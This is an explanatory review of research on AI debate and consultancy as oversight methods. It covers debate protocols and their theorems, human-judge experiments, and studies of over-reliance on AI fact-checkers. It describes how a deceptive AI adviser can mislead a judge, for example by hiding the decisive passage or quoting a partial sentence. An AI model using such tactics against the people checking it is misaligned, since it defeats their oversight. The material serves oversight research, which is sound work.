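*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that nobody writes out in full. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true instead of looking for the flaw. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns or loses points in proportion to the difference between that probability and his estimate in the next round. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's next estimate.

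Suppose Alice says that a program works because each of its ten parts works. One part has a bug that neither AI can find. Bob says that the program has almost no chance of working and that each part has a 90% chance. These estimates are consistent if exactly one part is broken. Alice has to pick a part to dispute, and her best option is to say that 90% is too low. If the debate then settles whether that part works, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time. Her average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

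But a dishonest Bob can give the same estimates when all ten parts work. Alice then gains only 0.1 points whichever part she picks, which is a small penalty for Bob given that his estimate for the whole program was off by almost 100 percentage points. With more levels, the penalty shrinks further.

The theorem therefore assumes that Alice can find a *ρ-stable* argument, meaning that if each smaller answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion they support has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. For example, *ρ* is 10 when ten parts must all work, but only 4 when a claim needs a majority of studies to support it and two thirds do. Points also become more valuable at each level, so catching Bob late makes up for any earlier losses.

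With *d* levels of argument, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and knows the answers to its parts can expect a payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). On average over many questions, Bob can limit any Alice to

P(Alice's answer is right) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *η* is a margin that he can shrink by doing more computing. An Alice who is right 70% of the time gets about 70% of the honest payoff. This limit holds even if her argument is unstable, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting true claims.

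These guarantees have limits. They concern averages, so Bob could do badly on a particular question. His winning strategy depends on Alice's, so she has to settle on hers before he looks for his. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but constructing him the way the proof does requires knowing the true answers. The bound on his size also grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each level. It contains a factor of about a billion for ten claims, and a 90-digit factor for 99.

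The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision lists them as coauthors.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a claim that is true if a majority of published papers support it. Alice lists the papers and says which of them are correct and support the claim. Bob first checks how easily a few false answers could overturn her conclusion, and if it is too easy, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a paper at random, and the debate continues about that paper. Bob doesn't have to know where Alice is lying or estimate any probabilities.

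Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the claim. If there is really no majority, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misreported. Bob samples from the two thirds that she listed as supporting it, so his chance of picking a false one is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

As with a schedule that breaks a quarter of its requirements, 11 samples are then enough for a 95% chance of catching a lie.

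Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim. A single false answer among those 50 would overturn the majority, and Bob has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it with one sample. He would have to check practically the whole list to be confident of finding it. The protocol disallows this argument and Alice loses, even if all 50 papers do support the claim. Li and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on dozens of fuzzy judgments all being exactly right.

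Other claims need a more general measure, which Li and colleagues take from complexity theory. Bob gives each of Alice's answers a weight, so that any set of false answers that would overturn her conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, which is equivalent to the *ρ* of prover-estimator debate. Bob finds the weights with this sum by solving a standard optimization problem, then picks an answer at random with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false answer.

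The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose the bridge is fit for trucks only if its load test is valid in cold weather and a majority of 99 inspection reports are favorable, and Alice says that the test is valid and that 66 reports are favorable. The test gets a weight of 1, because an error there alone would overturn her conclusion. At least 17 of the 66 reports would have to be false to overturn it, so each gets a weight of 1/17. The total is about 4.9, so Bob should check the load test about a fifth of the time. An argument of this kind can include one decisive fact with little harm, but not a long list of facts that must all be true, because each adds 1 to the total. By contrast, the robustness that lets Chen and colleagues do without a second AI corresponds to equal weights for all the answers.

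If the debate goes through several levels, Bob has to pick a false answer at each of them. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of exposing a false claim. About 190 debates would raise that chance to 95%. If each claim rests on 99 smaller ones, there are 99³, or 970,299, final questions in total. A person wouldn't have to judge all 190 debates, because Bob can predict human answers in the model. He could run the debates himself and bring the person an answer that Alice got wrong.

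This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. It works for every false claim, not just on average, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does. That should make training easier. But Alice still has to know the answer to every question she might face, and the judge still has to answer the last question correctly. None of the papers on the three repairs involved training a model, so they don't show whether real AIs would learn the honest strategies.

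The sensitivity limit also excludes many arguments that people care about. A mathematical proof usually fails if any of its steps fails, and a contract with 1,000 passages that must all be correct has a sensitivity of 1,000. Grouping the passages into ten parts of ten sections with ten passages each leaves the sensitivity at 10³, or 1,000. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean and using debate only for fuzzier claims, but contracts have no alternative like Lean.

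### The limit of treating judgment as a black box

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, there are *d* levels, and the final questions are all different. Then any method that gives a wrong verdict with a probability of at most *ε* must use at least

(1 − 2*ε*) *ρ*^*d*

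human judgments. With *ρ* = 4, three levels and a 5% chance of error, that is 58. If all 99 smaller claims must be true at each of the three levels, it is about 873,000. The total includes the human answers that Bob predicts for himself. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, a person may answer only one question, but Bob has to check all the others.

The proof assumes conditions that favor the checker. Bob is honest, he and the judge can see the whole argument, and they can choose each question based on earlier answers. But for any plan they follow, there is a set of answers that the plan will probably miss and that would overturn the conclusion if false. When the plan misses those answers, Bob and the judge can't tell a true argument from a false one.

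This works only because the theorem treats human judgment as a black box. Bob and the judge can ask for the answer to any question, but they can't infer it from the answers to other questions. All the debate theorems that involve human judgment make this assumption. According to Li and colleagues, a protocol that accepts more sensitive arguments will probably have to relax it. They consider full access to the workings of human judgment implausible, because it would be like reading the code of human judgment, but partial access might be enough.

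## Is it enough to be handed the AI's evidence, or does questioning it help?

The debate theorems only require the judge to answer one small question correctly at the end. Most experiments with people use a looser format in which the judge follows the whole debate and then picks an answer. Some of these judges could only read what the debaters had prepared, while others could ask questions, so the results give some idea of how much asking questions helps.

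### A story the judge has not read

The main experiments use 6,737 multiple-choice questions that Pang, Parrish and colleagues published in *QuALITY* (2021). The questions are about 381 texts, most of them old science-fiction stories a few thousand words long. Writers read each text in full before writing questions about it. At least three other people then answered each question with no time limit, and five more answered it with only 45 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. Half of the questions count as hard, meaning most of the hurried readers got them wrong.

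Some of the official answers are disputable. When new readers answered the hard questions with no time limit, their majority vote matched the official answer 89% of the time. Michael and colleagues, who used a stricter selection of hard questions, estimated that a judge who had read the story would be right only about 92.5% of the time.

Researchers create an information gap by giving the story to the advisers but not to the judge. They usually keep two of the four answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The advisers argue for their assigned answers and can quote from the story.

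### Excerpts helped, but arguments did not

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges finished arguments and no chance to reply. Fourteen freelance writers argued for assigned answers in up to 500 characters and added one to three excerpts from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, saw the arguments and excerpts for both answers side by side. They could also open the full story, but they had only 90 seconds in total.

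For comparison, the judges answered other questions with the story and the excerpts but no arguments, or with the story alone. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts added, and 71.7% with both the excerpts and the arguments. The ranking was the same on the remaining questions. So excerpts from both sides helped, and adding the arguments didn't help further.

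Judges also tended to favor the answer that came with more material. Each additional excerpt made them about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and every ten additional words of argument made them about 1 percentage point more likely to do so. Length didn't indicate which answer was right, since the arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

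Perhaps the arguments were unhelpful because neither writer could respond to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having ten writers add rebuttals. The researchers kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, gave them up to five minutes for each judgment and let them decline to answer. With the story and all the excerpts, these judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, the figures were 72.2% and 20.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers changed the payments so that answering was worthwhile only with at least 75% confidence, judges gave wrong answers 13% to 14% of the time, with or without arguments.

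One of the questions shows that a genuine excerpt can be used to support both the right and the wrong answer. The question asks for an alien ship's main concern. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Writers on both sides quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The honest writer took this as proof of whom the ship served, while the other argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The honest writer also pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no excerpt can prove that, just as the honest player in the pixel game could not point to blank space.

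These experiments tested whether arguments help someone who can already see excerpts from both sides and skim the story. The bridge official could skim the engineering report too, but would learn much less from half an hour with 400 technical pages than these judges could from a few minutes with a short story.

### Judges who could question human experts

Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge, who could question the experts under the rules for interactive debate described earlier. Nineteen people, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as judges and experts. The study had no group of judges who answered without help, but judges gave a probability for each answer before the experts had written anything. In 91% of debates, these starting probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

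Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between human experts and in 74% of the 96 consultancies. They could ask questions in both, and the limits on text per round were the same, so the ten-point difference is mostly due to the opposing expert. In consultancies, judges saw more of the story (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5% in debates) and took more rounds to decide (four, compared with 2.7). So a judge who sees more genuine evidence can still do worse if one side has chosen all of it.

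Debate also improved calibration. Michael and colleagues grouped verdicts by the judges' confidence and compared the confidence in each group with the judges' accuracy. The average gap was 11 percentage points for debates and 17 for consultancies. Judges were overconfident under both protocols when they were nearly certain. In debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

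Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a judge who put 95% on a wrong answer lost 4.32 points. Judges in consultancies with human experts were right three quarters of the time, but they lost so much when they were confidently wrong that their average score was −1.24. They could have scored −1 by saying 50% at the start and asking nothing. The penalty for extra rounds explains less than 0.2 points of their average loss. In debates, the average score was −0.89.

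The comparison has some weaknesses. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over those months. The difference in accuracy was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and the calculation treats all sessions as independent even though some shared a story or a question.

In another part of the study, GPT-4 took the experts' place, and the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. An opponent adds little if it finds no new evidence and judges can already tell easily when the first AI is wrong.

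### The same debate with and without questions

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of questioning. In its static debates, the judge read a finished transcript of three rounds. In its interactive debates, the judge could comment or ask a question after each of the first two rounds, and both debaters saw these messages. Every transcript had at most 900 words of argument, with a limit per round of 300 words for a consultant and 150 for each debater.

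GPT-4-Turbo played all the advisers. For each turn it wrote 16 arguments, and another copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the one it found most convincing. Khan and colleagues trained 30 paid workers as judges on easier questions and kept 21, chosen for how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their verdicts. In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and did not find out which verdicts were right.

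Judges had identical accuracy with static and interactive debates. They did better with each than with the corresponding version of consultancy (*p* = 0.001 for static and 0.048 for interactive). Judges without a transcript were right 60% of the time on a separate set of 24 questions.

| Who argued | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 74% | 84% |
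| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 arguments | 78% | 88% |

So an opponent added about ten points in this experiment, while the judge's questions made no detectable difference. But each version of debate had only about 240 verdicts, so even if these were all independent, the experiment could have missed a benefit or harm of five or six points from questioning.

Khan and colleagues call the result surprising, since questions let judges steer a debate toward whatever they are unsure about. One likely explanation is that the debaters already had a reason to bring up the most damaging evidence, and a judge who hasn't read the story would struggle to think of anything they missed. The judges also had only two chances to ask questions. In a survey of 16 of them during an earlier round, 44% said more than three rounds would be useful.

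Questions might be more useful when there is no opponent, but the experiment doesn't test this cleanly. Even in static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and the human judge read the exchange. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between these sessions and the ones in which the judge asked the questions, so a person who hasn't read the story may be no better at questioning an AI than another AI would be. A clean test would need a group of judges who only read one adviser's finished case, like the official with six passages. None of these experiments had such a group.

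Some indirect evidence suggests that questioning a single adviser helps. When the final judge was also an AI, Khan and colleagues found that more rounds of questions made consultancy more accurate, mainly because consultants defending wrong answers became less convincing. More rounds didn't make debates more accurate. But each round also added more text, which may explain part of the improvement in consultancy.

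Model strength probably doesn't fully explain why the results for GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo differ. In an early trial with 567 verdicts, Khan and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues, without picking the best of several arguments, and debate still beat consultancy. The two groups used different prompts and judges, and Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds. Any of these could account for the different results.

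Khan and colleagues also tested whether the judges' confidence was useful. In static debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. In debates, judges tended to be less confident than their accuracy justified, which is safer than overconfidence for someone deciding about a bridge. Combining up to six judges' verdicts on the same question, and giving more weight to the confident ones, raised the accuracy of debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a different debate on the question, so combining the verdicts may have made up for the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'.

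### How judges reached wrong verdicts

Both groups read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded what went wrong. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts that each problem contributed to. A verdict could have several causes, and the groups defined some categories slightly differently.

| Problem | Human experts, consultancy | Human experts, debate | GPT-4-Turbo, consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo, debate |
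|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge could not get key evidence out of a consultant defending a wrong answer | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| The adviser defending the right answer used the evidence badly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| The judge overlooked an argument or evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| The judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
| The debater defending the right answer did not respond to the opponent | – | 21% | – | 26% |

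The figures for human experts come from only about 25 wrong verdicts under each protocol. Khan and colleagues had 161 in all.

The most common problem in consultancy was that the judge never saw the passage that would have settled the question. Consultants typically quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided the ones that contradicted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence but usually didn't get it. When a consultant said there was none, the judge couldn't tell whether this was true.

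Careful questioning occasionally worked. Michael and colleagues describe a consultancy in which the judge got the right evidence out of the expert, but they expect this to become harder when there is more evidence and when experts are better at hiding things.

Debates, by contrast, usually failed because the debater defending the right answer chose a weaker passage or repeated an old one when it could have quoted a decisive one. Better debaters would in principle fix this, whereas a better consultant defending a wrong answer would be better at hiding the decisive passage. In debates between AIs, the difficulty of demonstrating the answer with quotations also contributed to 26% of the wrong verdicts.

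Letting the judge decide when to stop also caused some mistakes. In a third of the wrong verdicts on human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer, before anyone could correct the judge's latest reasoning. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds partly to avoid this. Michael and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of requiring one more round in either situation.

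### Why the consultant is wrong half of the time

In both studies, the researchers assigned the consultant a wrong answer half of the time. The judge therefore began with even odds, as in debate, which makes the two methods comparable. Outside the laboratory, an AI that chooses its own answer may be right far more often, and the accuracy of consultancy depends heavily on how often the AI is right.

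Human consultants defending a wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time. With an overall accuracy of 74%, judges must have accepted about 88% of the right answers, if the two halves were equally large. Suppose judges behaved in the same way with a consultant who was right 90% of the time. Their accuracy would be

0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% = 85%,

slightly above the 84% for debate. But a judge who accepted every answer without asking anything would be right 90% of the time.

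Checking is still useful, because someone who checks an AI's claims mostly wants to catch the false ones. If ten out of 100 answers were wrong, the judge in a consultancy would accept four of the wrong answers and reject about eleven right ones. In debates, if judges were as accurate on wrong claims as on right ones, they would accept one or two wrong answers and reject about fourteen right ones. Debate would then be better at rejecting wrong answers (soundness) but slightly worse at accepting right ones (completeness). Judges would also probably trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right, and they might then accept more than four of the ten wrong answers.

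The same design had an odder effect with GPT-4. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended a right one. GPT-4 lied badly enough for judges to notice, but when it argued honestly, they wondered whether they had missed a lie. If GPT-4 had defended the right answer 90% of the time and judges had remained equally suspicious, their accuracy would have fallen from 80% to about 75%.

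Later experiments often let the AI choose its answer, as in the open consultancy that Kenton and colleagues tried with AI judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses open consultancy for all its participants and tests simple additions to it. The AI gives fewer wrong answers when it can choose, so researchers need more questions to measure how often people accept them.

### What a verified quotation rules out

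All the advisers in the hidden-text debates and consultancies could quote the story in a way the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues used a system similar to the one in Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The adviser puts a quotation between markers, and a program searches the story for it, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The judge sees matching quotations in green and all others in yellow, so a quotation with one wrong word is marked the same way as an invented one.

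Without such a system, an adviser could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who hasn't read the real story couldn't tell. With it, a dishonest adviser has to use real passages but can still quote only part of a sentence. If an engineer had written "I cannot confirm that the bridge is safe for trucks," the adviser could quote just "the bridge is safe for trucks," and those words would appear in green. A debate opponent could quote the full sentence, but in a consultancy the judge would have to think to ask for it.

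Khan and colleagues measured how quotations affect a judge's accuracy, but only with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate when given quotations without arguments, less accurate when given both, and least accurate when given arguments without quotations. Parrish and colleagues similarly found that excerpts helped people and arguments did not. Free-text arguments give the dishonest side room to explain away inconvenient evidence. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments because they make debates easier for people to read and would be part of real uses of AI.

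Marking quotations as verified also helps only if the judge takes the marks into account. The AI judge was equally accurate with an early version of its instructions whether the researchers marked the quotations as verified or unverified. It began to discount unverified quotations only after the researchers rewrote the instructions. The human judges seem to have needed less prompting, as 81% of those surveyed said they relied mostly on quotations.

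The method needs a source that both sides accept and that contains the answer. A short story meets this condition, but a scientific question may depend on thousands of papers, and some of what an AI knows comes from patterns in its training data that no passage states. Khan and colleagues suggest other evidence for other subjects, such as simulations in mathematics and experimental data in physics. They limit their conclusions to cases where debaters can show the judge verified evidence.

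### More persuasive debaters and more persuasive consultants

Judges may make more mistakes as AIs become more persuasive, but Khan and colleagues found that this depends on whether the AI has an opponent. They built 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models, for example by having a model write up to 32 arguments and keep the most convincing. The debaters competed in a tournament with AI judges. Each debater argued for both answers to every question, so its rating measured how well it persuaded the judge regardless of which answer was right.

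When two copies of the same debater argued against each other, judges were more accurate if the debater had a higher rating. With consultants, judges were less accurate the more persuasive the consultant was. All the debaters were more convincing when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with skill. But extra optimization helped consultants more when they argued for wrong answers than for right ones.

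A plausible reason is that skilled debaters find the best evidence for their side, and a story usually contains better evidence for the right answer. When both sides search well, the judge sees that evidence. A skilled consultant arguing for a wrong answer also searches well, but only for passages that support it. Khan and colleagues also point out that the models had been trained to be helpful and honest, so they began as poor liars and had more to gain from practice.

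Most of this evidence comes from AI judges. In a smaller test with 519 human verdicts, debates between weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, led to lower accuracy than any of the GPT-4 experiments, and the weaker consultants were also less persuasive. But the two weaker models did about equally well with people, although the AI judges had rated them far apart, so AI judges' ratings are only a rough guide to how an AI will affect people. The human experts in the study by Michael and colleagues also fit the pattern. Accuracy was 84% when they debated, compared with 78% for GPT-4, and 74% when they acted as consultants, compared with 80% for GPT-4, but neither difference is statistically clear.

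These debaters became more persuasive by picking the best of several arguments. Nobody trained them to win, so they had no chance to learn a trick over thousands of debates. The result therefore doesn't show whether accuracy would keep rising under stronger pressure to win.

### What later work has retested

Adding an opponent has also helped in studies with other models and questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which judges already have beliefs, and judges were again more accurate with debate. Some of the benefit may come just from hearing both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges of the harder questions were right 57% of the time with one consultant, 62% with a separate consultant for each answer, and 66% with a debate.

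Researchers have also begun to run experiments in which the judge is less capable than the AI, instead of being denied a text that the AI can read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant, and its human judges had no expertise in the subject. This setup is closer to the situation of a mathematician checking one of OpenAI's proofs. As the title indicates, the debates helped people correct their judgments but didn't help weaker AI judges correct theirs.

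The finding that human judges gain nothing from questioning the debaters still rests mainly on 47 test questions and on GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023. GPT-4-Turbo often missed the best quotation for the right answer. Current models can search a long text much more thoroughly, which should leave judges with less to ask about in a debate. In a consultancy, more thorough searching would also help the AI find the one passage it needs to keep from the judge.

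## What should a fact-checker be shown: evidence, an explanation or a verdict?

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has no second AI to dispute the answer and may have only a minute or two to check it. Software can show that person relevant passages, an AI's explanation, a bare verdict of true or false, or a mix of these. In several experiments, explanations helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. Passages alone did less harm, but nobody in those experiments had picked them to mislead people.

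### Explanations save time and hide errors

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each. People had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to judge, and half of the claims were false. One group saw only the claim. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had picked. A third saw a short explanation from ChatGPT, which had read the same paragraphs and said whether the claim was true.

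People were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. Reading the explanation took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the paragraphs. But ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by copying its verdict. These figures are averages, and people's accuracy differed greatly between claims that ChatGPT got right and claims that it got wrong.

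| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Many participants wrote that the explanations looked convincing, especially when the explanations quoted the paragraphs. Participants who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and is buried in New York, but then gave those same places for his death and burial.

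Explanations for both answers resemble a static debate without verified quotations. They kept people from simply following ChatGPT, but they also made its correct answers less useful. ChatGPT's explanation supporting the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins as a baseball manager repeated that rank, while its explanation against the claim put him fifth. Readers had no source to check which was right. Showing people the paragraphs with a single explanation saved no time and did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing the paragraphs alone.

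ChatGPT's errors in that study were unintentional, whereas *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) had an AI defend wrong answers. Its 162 participants checked 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could search the full article, another saw three paragraphs that a keyword search had matched to the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify every answer. It still sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong.

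Overall accuracy was 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the AI's justification, and these differences were not significant. But the groups made very different kinds of mistakes. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the reported averages imply the following acceptance rates.

| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
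|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 19% |
| AI's justification | 25 | 98% | 60% |

Suppose people kept these habits with an AI that was wrong only 10% of the time. Their overall accuracy would be 92% with the justification and 89% with the full article, even though they would still accept most of the wrong answers. A company that measured only overall accuracy would choose the justification.

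The justifications also increased people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers. The group that saw them rated their trust in it at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups, but trusted their supporting information no more than the other groups trusted theirs. The justifications did the most harm when the answer was a list or summary, which is harder to check than a single place name.

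### Showing what the AI found without its conclusions

An AI may be good at finding evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind therefore tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output people should see. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Trained raters had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The participants were online workers not selected for fact-checking skill, and they could also search the web.

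The AI fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence score was the share of the runs they kept that gave that verdict.

The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and individual participants were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of participants was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. The researchers call this complementarity.

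They then tested ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help. Eight groups saw combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, and the last saw two full arguments for opposite verdicts. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. The 45% figure is an estimate based on the other two figures in its row.

| Help from the AI | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
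|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as doing worse with the AI's help than without it when the AI's verdict is wrong. By this measure, people over-relied on the full output, with or without a confidence score. They also over-relied on a verdict with only a confidence score, even though the score was never above 62% on these sentences. A verdict alone had a smaller effect that was not significant. The instructions had warned participants several times that the AI could be misleading.

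A bonus for accuracy didn't fix the problem. People without help did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but people who saw its reasoning and verdict still did much worse than the unaided group. Seeing the two opposing cases didn't make people rely too much on the AI, but it didn't help them when the AI was right either. The two cases contained twice as much text as any other form of help, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the AI to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

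Only the quotations significantly raised overall accuracy (*p* = 0.023). That is modest evidence given nine comparisons, and the quotations did not significantly beat the full output. The evidence that showing the AI's reasoning and verdict did harm when the AI was wrong is much clearer (*p* < 0.001). These results apply mainly to sentences on which the AI was unsure. When it was more confident, and usually right, some of the fuller forms of help worked better than quotations alone.

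The benefit of quotations didn't last as people became more practiced. In a follow-up, combining the AI's verdicts with votes from people who saw quotations raised accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%, but earlier participants could join that round. In the next round, people working without help reached 74.1% on the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's full output with a confidence score lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Combining the AI's verdicts with people's votes gave 90.3% accuracy when they voted without help and 90.5% when they saw quotations, so practice probably explains part of the earlier gain.

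Quotations also didn't save time. Every form of help made people slower than working alone, and search results and quotations were among the slowest.

### Do people open the evidence?

Evidence helps only if people read it, and in earlier studies just 10% to 28% of people clicked the links that an AI provided. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the evidence easier to reach by putting two short documents one click away, in the same window as the AI's verdict. Each of their 208 participants had up to five minutes for each of eight claims from fact-checking websites. They could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research.

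The researchers varied whether the prediction was right and whether the AI's certainty was above or below 50%. They also divided participants into three groups. One saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third saw only the verdict and the certainty score.

Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those given one. Yet explanations did not significantly increase reliance on wrong predictions. Participants relied on 36% of the wrong predictions without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the certainty. With about 70 people per group and four wrong predictions each, the study could easily have missed an increase of five percentage points.

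Some participants used the documents to check the explanation, and one wrote that reading the explanations revealed "errors in the AI's logic". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, reports that people often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. Each explanation cited the document it relied on, which made checking easier.

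This doesn't contradict the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found. They compared people who saw the AI's output with people who didn't, whereas everyone in the experiment by Warren and colleagues saw a verdict. That experiment shows what an explanation adds to a verdict, but it can't show how much harm the verdict did. Participants could also avoid a mistake by asking for more research.

The design also pushed people to pay attention to the AI. In a pilot with no time limit, the researchers asked whether each claim was true, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI's output. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit. A tool may therefore encourage more independent checking by asking "Is this claim true?" than by asking "Do you want to use the AI's answer?"

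### Who picked the evidence?

None of these studies tested evidence from an AI that was trying to mislead. Si and colleagues used a search program that picked paragraphs related to the claim, whether they supported it or not. Irons and colleagues used a keyword search that included the AI's answer, so a wrong answer brought up different paragraphs from a right one, but the program was not designed to persuade people to accept either. Warren and colleagues chose the claims and documents themselves and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable.

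Even a neutral selector can omit evidence that a reader needs. In the study by Si and colleagues, the ten paragraphs lacked at least one necessary sentence for 18.5% of the claims, and people who relied on the paragraphs were less accurate on those claims. Search engines can do worse when reliable pages are scarce. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* that searching for information about false news could raise belief in it by about 20%. The increase was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information.

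The study by Jain and colleagues comes closest to testing a biased selector. Participants saw quotations the AI had chosen in the run that produced its final verdict, so when that verdict was wrong, the quotations seemed to support a wrong conclusion. People who saw only those quotations and the search results were still right 64.0% of the time, about as often as people without help. This is encouraging, but the AI was mistaken rather than hostile. Its developers had trained it to look for evidence on both sides, and participants could see the rest of its search results.

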